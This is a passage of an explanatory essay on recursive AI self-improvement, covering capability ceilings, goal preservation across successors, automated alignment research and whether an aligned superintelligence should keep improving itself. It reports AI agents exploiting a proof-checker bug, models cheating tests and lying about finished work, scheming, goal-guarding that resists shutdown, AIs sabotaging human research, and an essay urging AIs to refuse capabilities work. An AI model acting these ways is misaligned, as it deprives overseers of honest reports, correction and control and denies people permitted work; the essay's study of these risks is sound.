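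These figures are not forecasts. Ho and colleagues' own range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain a year, and progress would probably slow as the software neared its limit. But the table shows that a high ceiling adds little time for planning. At the sixfold rate, each order of magnitude takes about 15 months, long enough for a government to notice a change and respond. At ten times that pace, each takes about seven weeks.

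The early gains may matter more than the later ones. Forethought estimates that software would learn as efficiently as the brain after the first five of the 12 orders of magnitude. Those five would take a little over six years at the sixfold rate, and less than eight months at ten times that pace.

### What the extra compute would buy

Even if we knew the ceiling in effective compute, we wouldn't know what a system at the ceiling could do. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, capability rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. If that trend continued, 12 orders of magnitude would add about 4.6 points. GPT-5 is about one point above GPT-4, so reaching the ceiling would amount to four or five more gains of that size.

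They also fitted a line between their scale and the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete. On that line, the same 4.6 points would make the tasks tens of millions of times longer. Neither line is reliable that far beyond the data. Still, from the same figures, one suggests that reaching the ceiling would take a few more product releases' worth of progress, while the other suggests that a model at the ceiling could complete a single task requiring tens of thousands of years of human work. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that steady growth in effective compute could bring linear growth in ability, exponential growth or anything in between.

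Theorists do have an upper bound on ability, called Universal AI. Genewein and colleagues describe it through AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that starts with every world a computer program could simulate and gives the simpler ones more weight. AIXI drops the worlds that its observations contradict and always takes the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining worlds. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as average performance across all tasks that a computer program can describe, with more weight on the simpler tasks, and no agent can score higher than AIXI on that measure.

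However, no computer can run AIXI. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but each small improvement in the crude versions takes enormously more computing power. The bound therefore proves that intelligence has an endpoint, but we can't tell from it how close a real machine could get.

Firmer limits can be just as unhelpful. A superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because the game has too many positions to search, but programs that are far from perfect already beat every human player.

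### What could stop growth sooner

Genewein and colleagues list frictions that might halt progress well below any physical limit, and pair each with something that might overcome it. A friction that blocks one of their four routes to superintelligence would not necessarily block the others. For example, if making models bigger stopped improving them, developers could still run millions of copies of existing models and organise them into teams.

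A shortage of data is the best-known obstacle to continued improvement. Developers may run out of good human writing later this decade, and models that train indiscriminately on their own output get worse. But AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, and models may similarly be able to produce good data when they can test their output.

Research also gets harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI systems do the research, though, running 18 times as many takes more computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so it would take a little over a year before 18 times as many could run at the same cost. They conclude that harder research may slow progress only slightly, although AI researchers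 would still have to wait for experiments.

They take two other frictions more seriously. One is the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that a system trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones. A model that had read only texts from before Newton probably could not have reasoned its way to general relativity. If the hypothesis is right, progress would depend on testing new concepts against the physical world, and the loop would slow to the speed of laboratory science.

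Evaluation is a problem because people have no general test for abilities beyond their own, so an improving system may learn to exploit flaws in the test instead of becoming more capable. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents warned the others, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. If nobody had looked closely, the scores would have kept rising without any progress in the mathematics.

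Energy could start to slow progress within a few years. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the chips' electricity use grew as fast from Forethought's starting point, it would rise a hundredfold in about five years, to between 10 and 30% of the current world supply.

### An early stall

A plateau would give people time to plan only if it came while they could still steer the process and they could tell it would last. An early stall near today's level of capability would meet the first condition, because people still direct the research.

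Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI progress might level off. Gains from scale might diminish, or more data and computing power might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Getting past either limit would take a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all current leading models. Chip factories and electricity grids might also expand too slowly, or a shock might cut the supply of chips or power.

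Anthropic thinks this unlikely because none of its curves has flattened yet. That is weak evidence about where they might flatten, since an S-shaped curve looks exponential until quite near its middle. Anthropic's better argument is that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this work, so poor research judgement might slow the loop without stopping it. The acceleration that METR measured in October also makes a stall look further off than it did when Anthropic wrote in June.

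If AI stopped improving soon, its effects on the world would still grow. In its first weeks of use in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find security flaws, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, faster than people could patch them. Computing is also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of computing for a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if current trends continue. At a fourfold annual fall, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Many more people could then do what only the richest laboratories can do now, and societies would have to cope with that. Anthropic nonetheless thinks that, of the futures it considers, an early stall would leave governments and societies the most time to adapt.

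It is hard to know whether a stall will last. Ho and colleagues used simulated scores to test how quickly their method could detect a change of trend. The method usually caught a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed. They tested only accelerations, and a slowdown may be no easier to spot. Even if a slowdown is correctly detected, someone could still have the missing idea next month.

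### A temporary bottleneck

A temporary bottleneck looks the same as a ceiling while it lasts. Anyone who planned around the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss curve would have had the wrong plan when the curve steepened in 2026.

Some bottlenecks are easier to foresee. Growth in computing power, for example, may slow before 2030. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect using a model in which time horizons grow in proportion to computing power, so slower growth in computing power means slower growth in time horizons. But the model assumes that software alone can't drive an intelligence explosion, and METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. So a shortage of chips might slow AI less than the model predicts.

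People can estimate when a shortage of power stations or chip factories will end by counting the ones under construction. Governments could use the years of shortage to plan, provided that people still controlled the AI systems when it began. They would also have to expect a jump in AI capability when the shortage ended and developers applied the software ideas that had accumulated.

### Technological maturity

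Technological maturity is the point at which a civilisation has invented nearly everything that physics allows. It would come long after software reached its ceiling, because drug trials, building factories and experiments on living things take time however clever the researcher is. A self-improving system might reach the software ceiling in 18 months and still need decades to develop the remaining technologies.

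This plateau would be the most likely to last, but it would come too late for planning how to steer the process. By then, AI systems far more capable than people would have done most of the inventing. If people still had a say, it would be because they had made arrangements much earlier, which is what the time to plan was supposed to allow.

Maturity would also be hard to recognise. Engineers could compare their chips with Landauer's limit to see how much room for improvement was left, but software has no comparable measure. Genewein and colleagues point out that for many problems the only way to learn how good an approximate solution can get is to find one and run it. If a system reported that no better version of itself was possible, people would have no independent way to check.

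## Can a system keep its goals while it builds better versions of itself?

Each time a system builds a more capable successor, the successor's goals could differ slightly from its own. A system with goals has a good reason to prevent that, but whether it could is a much harder question.

### Why a system would guard its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the classic argument that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect their goals from change unless their designers counteract the tendency.

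Suppose a system whose goal is to look after books is choosing a successor. It compares the candidates by what would happen to the books, so one that wanted to burn them would do terribly, and the cleverer it was, the worse it would do. In a conference talk on the paper, which appeared online as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an arsonist trying to talk a book-loving agent into wanting to burn books. The agent has every reason to refuse, because it judges the proposed goal by its current one.

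A small change to a system's goals would affect everything it did from then on. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before they modify anything, and to spell out goals that their designers left implicit.

An agent might sometimes benefit from changing its goals. In a conflict, for example, it might gain by adopting a desire for revenge, even if taking revenge would also harm the agent itself. Rivals who could see this desire would hesitate to harm it. So goals may be less stable in a race between several self-improving systems than in a single system with no competitors.

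The argument applies to bad goals as much as good ones. A misaligned system would protect its goals from people trying to correct them, so it might also resist being shut down.

Omohundro also assumes that the system has definite goals and can inspect them. The goals of today's models emerge from training instead of being written down, and they are spread across an enormous number of numerical weights that neither the developers nor the models can read. Such a system could have every reason to pass on its goals but no clear statement of them to give its successor. It might even have reason not to build a successor at all.

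### The obstacle from logic

The strictest way for a system to verify its successor would be to prove that the successor will behave well, but mathematical logic limits such proofs.

Imagine a system that runs a hospital pharmacy. It gives a patient a combination of drugs only when it has proved that the combination is safe. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms and rules, called T here, which is strong enough to do arithmetic. The system wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T, but finds proofs the original would never get to. Before switching it on, the original tries to prove that everything the successor prescribes will be safe:

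1. The successor prescribes a combination only if T proves that it is safe.
2. If T proves that a combination is safe, then it is safe.
3. So whatever the successor prescribes is safe.

The trouble is in step 2. Anyone who trusts T believes it, but the original has to prove it using T, and in general it can't. The logician Martin Löb published the reason in 1955. Take any statement P. If T proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then T also proves P. With □P standing for "P is provable", Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the theorem like this:

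□(□P → P) → □P

Suppose P is "this combination is safe", and the combination is in fact lethal. If T could prove step 2 for this combination, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that the combination is safe. If T could prove step 2 for everything, it could prove everything, and its proofs would be worthless. So a sound T can prove step 2 only for combinations that it can already prove safe. The original can vouch for the successor case by case by finding the proofs itself, but the successor was meant to save it that work.

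The proof of the theorem is short. Suppose T proves "if P is provable, then P". We can construct a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then P". If T proved S, it would also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical, and the two together would give P. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves "if S is provable, then P is provable". Combined with the assumption, this gives "if S is provable, then P", which is S. T therefore proves S and, by the earlier argument, P.

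One way around the obstacle is to give the original stronger axioms than its successor. Let T+1 be T with an added axiom that whatever T proves is true. A system that uses T+1 can prove step 2 about a successor that uses T. But the successor then faces the original problem, and can fully trust only a system with weaker axioms than its own. Designers who wanted 50 generations could start with 50 layers of added axioms, and each generation would use one up, so the systems' axioms would get weaker even as the systems got faster.

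Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. They were looking for "tiling" agents, whose properties repeat from one successor to the next. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that they found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can prove that it should switch on the next, and none falls below a set level of reasoning strength.

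That did not solve the whole problem, because agents that trust their successors too easily fail in a different way. In the procrastination paradox, a line of agents has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Each agent can reason that it needn't press the button because the next one will make sure it gets pressed. If they all reason this way, nobody ever presses it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a narrow path between the two failures. Agents that trust their successors because they trust their own proofs become inconsistent, and agents that trust them for no reason put things off forever.

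The 2013 response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also includes a more modest remedy, letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then no longer needs to approve the second's future actions in advance. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

A cleverer successor will also make decisions that its predecessor cannot predict, so the predecessor has to trust it. Theorists call reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. People do something similar when they drive to a new city without planning every step, trusting their future selves to work out the rest on the way. By 2019, according to Demski and Garrabrant, the results on Vingean reflection covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for an outcome above some threshold.

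### Confidence instead of proof

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities, which most decisions rely on. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to sketch tiling results for agents that maximize expected value. Under its definition, one agent trusts another if it would choose not to modify the other when given the chance.

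Agents that follow the most popular theories of rational choice can fail this test even when judging themselves. Such an agent may want to threaten a rival with costly retaliation but know that it would see no point in carrying out the threat when the time came. It would therefore want to change itself into an agent that would retaliate, which is close to Omohundro's case of the taste for revenge.

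Demski and colleagues study agents that act as they would have wanted to commit to acting beforehand. In their most developed theorem, the agent knows the rule it will use to choose, but not what the rule will pick. Under certain assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The assumptions are severe. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot set off further modifications, which rules out the long chains of self-improvement that people worry about. The agent must also know how good its future choices will be before it knows what they are, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They say such theorems are a long way from offering much practical advice.

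One missing piece is a theory of how confident an agent should be in claims it hasn't yet proved or disproved. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner could work out everything its successor would do and would not need to trust it. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, drops this assumption. It assigns probabilities to unproved statements and keeps revising them, so that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. It also handles statements about its own beliefs well. But its early probabilities can be almost anything, and when Demski and a colleague tried to combine it with a decision rule, they did not get a tiling theorem.

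In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improving machine called the Gödel machine, which runs a program while searching for proofs. It rewrites any part of its code, including the proof search, once it has proved that the rewrite will earn more expected reward than leaving the code alone and searching further. Every proof must use the reward defined in the original axioms, so a rewrite can't replace the goal, provided that the axioms correctly describe the machine and its surroundings. But the machine passes up every improvement that it can't prove is one. Löb's theorem also affects it, because a rewrite may change how the machine judges later rewrites, and the machine can't prove in general that its own future proofs will be right.

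Practical systems use tests instead. Some coding agents edit their own code, keep a family tree of the modified versions, and mostly extend the branches that score best on programming benchmarks. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that an agent's score is a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement. They propose judging a version by how well its descendants do. Their finding is about coding skill, but goals could have the same problem, since a successor that behaves well in every test may still be bad at passing its goals on.

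Löb's theorem rules out a system using its own reasoning to become certain about an equally strong successor. It doesn't stop anyone from training a successor, and today's models do not act on proofs anyway. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the formal limits as bounds on self-improvement that do not make it impossible, and requires only approximate trust in the successor over a limited period. With approximate trust there will be some error at every step, so the question becomes what happens to the errors over many steps.

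### Do errors add up or get corrected?

Suppose each generation passes on its goals with 99% fidelity. After 50 generations, about 60% is left (0.99 to the power 50), and after 100, about 37%. To keep 90% after 50 generations, each step would need a fidelity of about 99.8%. If 99% is instead the chance that a generation passes on its goals intact, the chance that all 50 do is about 60%. At one generation every three months, 50 generations would take twelve and a half years.

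This calculation assumes that nobody repairs errors. Scribes copying a manuscript can't repair them if they have only the previous copy and no way to tell which words are wrong. The calculation also treats fidelity as a single quantity, although a slight change to an important goal could do more harm than a large change to a trivial one.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training models on human feedback, takes a more hopeful view based on corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, change or shutdown by the people responsible for it. In a 2017 essay, Christiano argued that a sufficiently corrigible system will help its overseers find and fix its faults, including gaps in its corrigibility, and so tends to become more corrigible over time. Christiano called this a broad "basin of attraction", like a bowl in which a ball dropped on the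 side still rolls to the bottom. If Christiano is right, designers don't need to get a system's goals exactly right, because a system that starts close enough will move closer.

A toy calculation shows how much the total error depends on whether each generation reduces or amplifies the error it inherits. Suppose each generation adds one percentage point of new error. If it also removes a fifth of the inherited error, the total climbs towards five points and levels off, because at five points the amount removed equals the amount added. If it instead makes the inherited error a tenth worse, the total reaches about 98 points after 25 generations.

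The inherited error can shrink only if the system notices its faults and regards them as faults, and if its overseers can tell a good fix from a bad one. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI will fix whatever it sees as a flaw, which may not be what people see as one. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined is likely to become more dangerous. Some people do grow kinder as they grow wiser, but they already had kind impulses, and an AI may have none. Even if training gave an AI something like human curiosity, the AI might, on reflection, replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth, and so remove the trait its designers had worked to instil.

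Demski and Garrabrant give a cleaner example, the quantilizer. Most theoretical agents take whichever action scores highest, which can go badly wrong if the scores contain mistakes, because the highest score may be the biggest mistake. A quantilizer starts from a range of actions that people consider safe on the whole and picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1%. This limits the expected damage from a bad score, but a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that choose actions the same way.

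So the basin can't include every disposition that looks safe. Corrigibility is a better candidate than most, because a corrigible system has a reason to ask people about its mistakes. But even a well-meaning successor has to work out what its predecessor wanted. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to helping a toddler. Some of a toddler's aims make no sense to an adult, and you could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by setting up the questions in the right way. The basin argument is most convincing in the early generations, when people can still judge the fixes.

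Hardly anyone has directly measured whether goals survive self-improvement. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a small language model revise its answers to 189 tasks over up to 20 rounds, and scored how much the answers drifted in meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern. Average drift rose at first and levelled off after three to five rounds, as the basin view would predict, though it kept rising on 68 of the tasks. This is weak evidence either way, because the study tracked changes in answers, which may reveal little about goals, and because the paper gives the share of tasks that settled down as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

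### What one model passes to the next

Developers already train models on text that other models wrote, so a trait can pass from one model to another without anyone intending it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass even through text that never mentions it. In their experiment, summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for instance, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Then they trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student sometimes picked up the obsession. When asked for its favourite animal, it gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

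Cloud and colleagues also found that a misaligned teacher could make its student misaligned in this way, even after they filtered the numbers. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, or a very similar one. A successor made by training the previous model further would meet that condition, but one trained from scratch might not.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small open model from Alibaba, and another group found it in a small Google model. But the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of extra weights instead of the model's own. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes the GPT models, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains those results. If it does, developers could block this route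 by using a different training method. Otherwise, they could read all of a successor's training data and still not know what it would inherit.

It is also unclear how long good traits last. In 2026 Anthropic used Claude agents to train known faults out of a model, but did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers use such training to make models more capable, so an improvement that did not survive it would be of little use to the next generation.

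### Letting AI do the alignment work

The Anthropic experiment tested a larger plan, in which AI systems do the research needed to align their successors. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes how agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, such as deception, flattery, or compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). The agents improved their methods step by step against a set of safety tests. The best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each to develop an idea.

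The people submitted their ideas only once, while the agents could keep trying, so the comparison favours the agents. The comparison is still useful, since this kind of work mostly requires trying many things quickly. But the approach works only where someone has already described the failure and built a test for it. Anthropic calls such tests proxies for misalignment in the real world, and adds that the training may have damaged abilities it did not measure. An agent might also hide a step, such as using the benchmark data, to get its method past the automated review.

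*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), looks beyond these well-described failures. It examines a plan in which people first satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 then helps to produce the evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people do less of the work each time. If Agent 1 will do alignment research itself, people also need to know whether they will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent 2. The pharmacy system had a similar difficulty, because it had to approve judgements that its successor had not yet made.

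Bowkis and colleagues argue that the chain can fail even if no agent is scheming. Capabilities researchers can train a model and check whether its benchmark score went up. Alignment researchers can't safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. They test substitutes, such as honesty evaluations or weaker models, and then must judge what the results imply about the real system. People are systematically bad at some of these judgements. Agents that learn from human approval will learn to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

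Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put "scheming test" in a file name and so tip off the model being tested. Models also cut corners more when the work gets harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples, according to company figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite.

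Even a set of correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion. Say the odds that the next agent is scheming start out even, and ten studies each halve them. If the studies are independent, the odds end up at 1 to 1,024. But all ten might depend on the same assumption about how models behave, and if that assumption is wrong, they all fail together. In the worst case they provide no more evidence than a single study, which leaves a one in three chance of scheming. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, since they have the same weights and training.

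Scientists in other fields eventually catch errors like this. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers might discover their error only after someone has deployed a misaligned system, when it may be too late to correct it.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways of training agents to do better. Developers could train them on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of past honesty evaluations, and hope that the skill carries over. But people would need judgement they lack to check whether it had. Alternatively, people could break a hard question into easier parts, for example by having two AI systems debate it in front of a human judge. Existing debate methods suit arguments in which each step follows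 from the last, but a safety assessment has to weigh many uncertain findings that overlap.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes a more hopeful but narrower argument. It holds for low-stakes settings, where a system would have to do many bad things before the result became unacceptable, so people can correct it as they go. Under careful enough conditions, the first AI systems with broadly human abilities could plausibly do alignment research in such a setting. This seems right for much of the daily work, such as running experiments and writing code. It is much less plausible for the assessment used to decide whether to deploy the next agent, where a single wrong answer could lead to an unacceptable result.

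Conitzer objects to fully automating alignment work because people's last contribution to it would be building the system that takes it over. Conitzer allows one possible exception, for a system that simulates humans so faithfully that consulting the simulations amounts to consulting people. A less faithful simulation would be a learned model of people, which a system that someone had tried to align would presumably already contain.

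If people are no longer involved, they also can't learn from unexpected failures and correct for them. Conitzer points out that leading models have failed in several new ways in the last two years, such as reasoning models jailbreaking themselves, and is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated these failures.

The objection is strongest if errors only accumulate, because the last human contribution would then have to be nearly perfect. If Christiano is right about the basin, people would only have to get close enough for the system to correct the remaining errors, but nobody knows how close that is. Conitzer has the impression that even the people most enthusiastic about automated alignment research do not feel at all ready for recursive self-improvement.

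## Should an aligned superintelligence go on improving itself?

Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence that wants what people want. It could design a more capable system, but it could not be certain that the new system would share its goals. If people let it decide whether to build that system, what would it choose, and would that choice be right?

Most writers on the subject have assumed that an aligned superintelligence would keep improving itself. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that making yourself smarter will probably get you more of whatever you want, so AI systems that can improve themselves probably will.

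### Would it want to?

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. A stronger successor threatens them in the same way that a stronger AI threatens people. Words like "want" and "fear" are shorthand here, since the argument only needs systems that act as if they had goals. It has five steps:

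1. Ability and goals are separate, so a very capable system could have almost any goals.
2. Whatever its goals, a capable system has reason to protect itself and gather resources, which makes it a dangerous rival to anyone whose goals differ.
3. Giving a more capable system the goals you intend is hard, for an AI as well as for people.
4. An AI that can improve itself will understand all this.
5. AI systems that understand it can hold back together, even if rivalry would otherwise push each of them on.

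Steps 1 and 2 come from the standard argument that people should fear AI, and neither depends on the builder being human. Step 3 looks more doubtful, because an AI might copy its own goals into its successor.

Salib answers with the example of an AI that its developers train by rewarding it for making paper clips. The AI can read the reward rule and train its successor on the same one, but it may not have learned to value what the rule rewards. It may instead value bending metal, because that is how it earned the reward. Its successor might discover that casting paper clips is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would be an improvement under the reward rule, but the original would see it as a competitor that uses up metal for the wrong purpose.

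In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, including those it had no use for, because it had learned to value keys. If an AI can't identify such goals in its own weights, it can't copy them into a successor.

For step 4, Salib ranks three abilities by difficulty. Most people can understand why a stronger AI might be dangerous, and GPT-4 could already explain it in 2024. Only a few people can push AI beyond the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. If abilities arrive in order of difficulty, an AI will see the danger before it can improve itself, and it will be able to improve itself before it can do so safely. Salib therefore predicts that, at least if the AI systems have any say, progress will level off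 at roughly human ability until somebody solves alignment. People would then have a fair chance of solving it first.

Step 5 rests on advantages that AI systems may have over people in keeping agreements. They might show each other their code, or work out what an exact copy of themselves would do, and at first there would be very few of them. Salib suggests that they might also sabotage human research to keep people from building something stronger. This offers little reassurance, because AI systems that secretly sabotage their developers' work are already out of control.

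So far, understanding the danger has not made models refuse to help build their successors. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, the company that develops it. This weakens the case that a model that sees the danger will hold back, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because today's models have little say in what they work on.

### Where the argument gives way

A system can become much more powerful without changing its goals, for example by running faster or on more chips. Salib accepts that better hardware is a fairly safe way to improve, but thinks that people might notice an AI building a chip factory, and that a mind running at enormous speed might develop new priorities. Salib also sees a problem with copies, because if the original's goal is "bend as much metal as I can", each copy will try to get the metal for itself.

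That reply is weaker for an aligned system. A goal like curing malaria doesn't depend on who does the curing, so a thousand copies of the system could share it without competing. The economists' growth model also relies mostly on gains of this sort. But developers often make a model cheaper to run by training a new one, which brings back the risk that the new model will have different goals.

Another objection is that the argument gives the wrong systems a reason to hold back. An AI with a goal simple enough to write in one line could check that its successor had the same goal. An AI that cared about everything people care about would find that check much harder, so it would be the more cautious of the two. Salib's chest-opening example is a partial answer, since training doesn't produce goals that anyone can write down, simple or not. But the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* raises the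 possibility that an AI made by today's methods could work out how to build a much more comprehensible one. If so, the first system able to check its successor's goal might well be one with a simple goal.

The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that an AI about as able as people could also begin with a successor only slightly more capable than itself, perhaps using the same training recipe that had produced a trustworthy system the last time. A reply in the forum discussion *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for runaway self-improvement) notes another advantage, which is that an AI could inspect itself and experiment on copies of itself. People can't do this with their own minds.

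A more damaging point in the same reply is that extra power might be worth some loss of fidelity. Suppose an AI expects a successor to achieve ten times as much of what it wants, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the successor will turn against it and achieve none of it. Building the successor still has eight times the expected value of not building it (0.8 × 10). Salib shows that self-improvement has a downside for an AI, but the AI would refuse only if the downside outweighed the benefit.

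The forum essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, written partly for future AI systems, urges them to refuse any work on more capable models that isn't purely for safety. It argues that each model would otherwise be building its own replacement, and that the companies that move fastest will take the least care. But the essay concedes that a company could retrain a model that refused, or keep trying until one agreed. One reader adds that an AI might reason as companies do and conclude that if it holds back, another company's AI will go ahead anyway.

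People acting out these situations have sometimes played the AIs as cautious. In one tabletop exercise that a reader of the essay describes, the misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves because they didn't think they could control the result. In a game based on *AI 2027*, the American AI stopped contributing until its company put people it trusted in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. Human players made these decisions, so the games are evidence of little beyond how natural the reasoning seems to people.

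The most serious gap in Salib's case is what happens once an AI is no longer cautious about improving itself. An AI that learns to align successors to itself has solved its own problem, but this helps people only if that AI was already aligned with them. Salib answers that if the problem were easy enough for such an AI, people would probably solve it too. But an AI only slightly better than people at research might solve it first, and Salib agrees that a superhuman one likely would.

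If the system was aligned with people from the start, the risk that a successor won't share its goals is a good reason to wait before improving itself, because people would lose out too. Once it can trust its successors, Salib's argument gives it no reason to stop at any particular level.

### Reasons to go on

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune explains why someone who takes the risks seriously would still do this work. He is a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI, so he has a stake in the answer, but he has also argued publicly for more work on safety. He begins with present suffering, such as parents losing children to leukaemia and many people lacking clean water, and says a superintelligence could perhaps cure every disease and make everyone rich without further damage to the planet.

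These benefits justify improving AI far beyond today's systems, but they don't by themselves justify improving it forever. The number of human diseases is large but finite, and once a system can cure them all, curing disease is no reason to build a successor a million times more capable. Clune also hopes for exploration of the stars and inventions nobody can yet conceive of, and those goals have no obvious end point.

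Clune also believes that people will inevitably build self-improving AI, and that careful people should therefore be among the builders. By the same reasoning, an aligned system would have reason to keep improving to stay ahead of less careful rivals, but only as far ahead as defence requires, and only until those rivals stop improving.

The best reason to continue may be that more capability could make further improvement safer. Clune and his colleagues have worked on methods that automatically search leading models for surprising abilities and failures, so that developers can fix them. A more capable system could presumably do this search better.

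Economists have made a more general version of this argument. In models by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, the danger of extinction rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. The risk climbs at first, but as people get richer and see the danger growing, they spend more on safety, and the risk peaks and then declines. If AI followed the same path, stopping halfway could leave people near peak risk.

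Growiec and Prettner, who summarise these models in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), add that the extra spending on safety may never happen if AI systems are in charge and their goals become fixed before anyone notices that growth is causing the danger. Extinction then becomes certain in the long run, even though nobody intended it.

### Reasons to stop

The simplest reason to stop is that each step carries some risk, and the risks may compound. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analyses an agent that can change itself and that judges each change by its current goals. Its future versions don't become misaligned if its only flaw is incomplete knowledge of the world, but its alignment can deteriorate exponentially if it sometimes fails to choose the best action. This is a theoretical result, but no real system chooses perfectly.

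As a superintelligence kept improving itself, people would also understand less and less of the technology keeping them alive. Growiec and Prettner describe a failure in which the AI stops working without ever turning hostile. By then it has replaced human machinery with automated factories and specialised computers that only it can run, and people can no longer understand technological progress. They would have to use their own labour to rebuild whatever technology they could recover, possibly amid violent conflict. Each further round of self-improvement makes that recovery harder, even if the improvement itself goes well.

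The decision to continue self-improvement would probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads, and everyone else would bear the same existential risk without having agreed to it. Growiec and Prettner think the public record of these decision-makers suggests an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Competition may push them to take more risk.

Alignment doesn't remove this difficulty, because people disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Growiec and Prettner compare three well-known ways of adding up human welfare. A system that maximised total welfare might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. One that maximised average welfare might keep the population small, through birth control or far worse means. One that maximised the welfare of the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone had the same. A weak AI would make rather similar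 improvements under any of these rules, such as better medicine and cheaper food, but a very powerful one could take its rule to the extreme. Further self-improvement therefore makes these unsettled disagreements matter more.

Finally, the system may already be able to do most of what people want. If so, the next version would add less value than the last one did, but building it may be no less risky.

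### When is one more step worth it?

A toy model helps to weigh these reasons against each other. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. Let V(n) be the value of the world once the system has improved itself n times, and let e be the chance that the next step destroys everything, leaving a value of zero. Taking the step makes sense only if

(1 − e) V(n+1) > V(n)

The left side is the value after one more step, multiplied by the chance of surviving it. The right side is the value of not taking the step.

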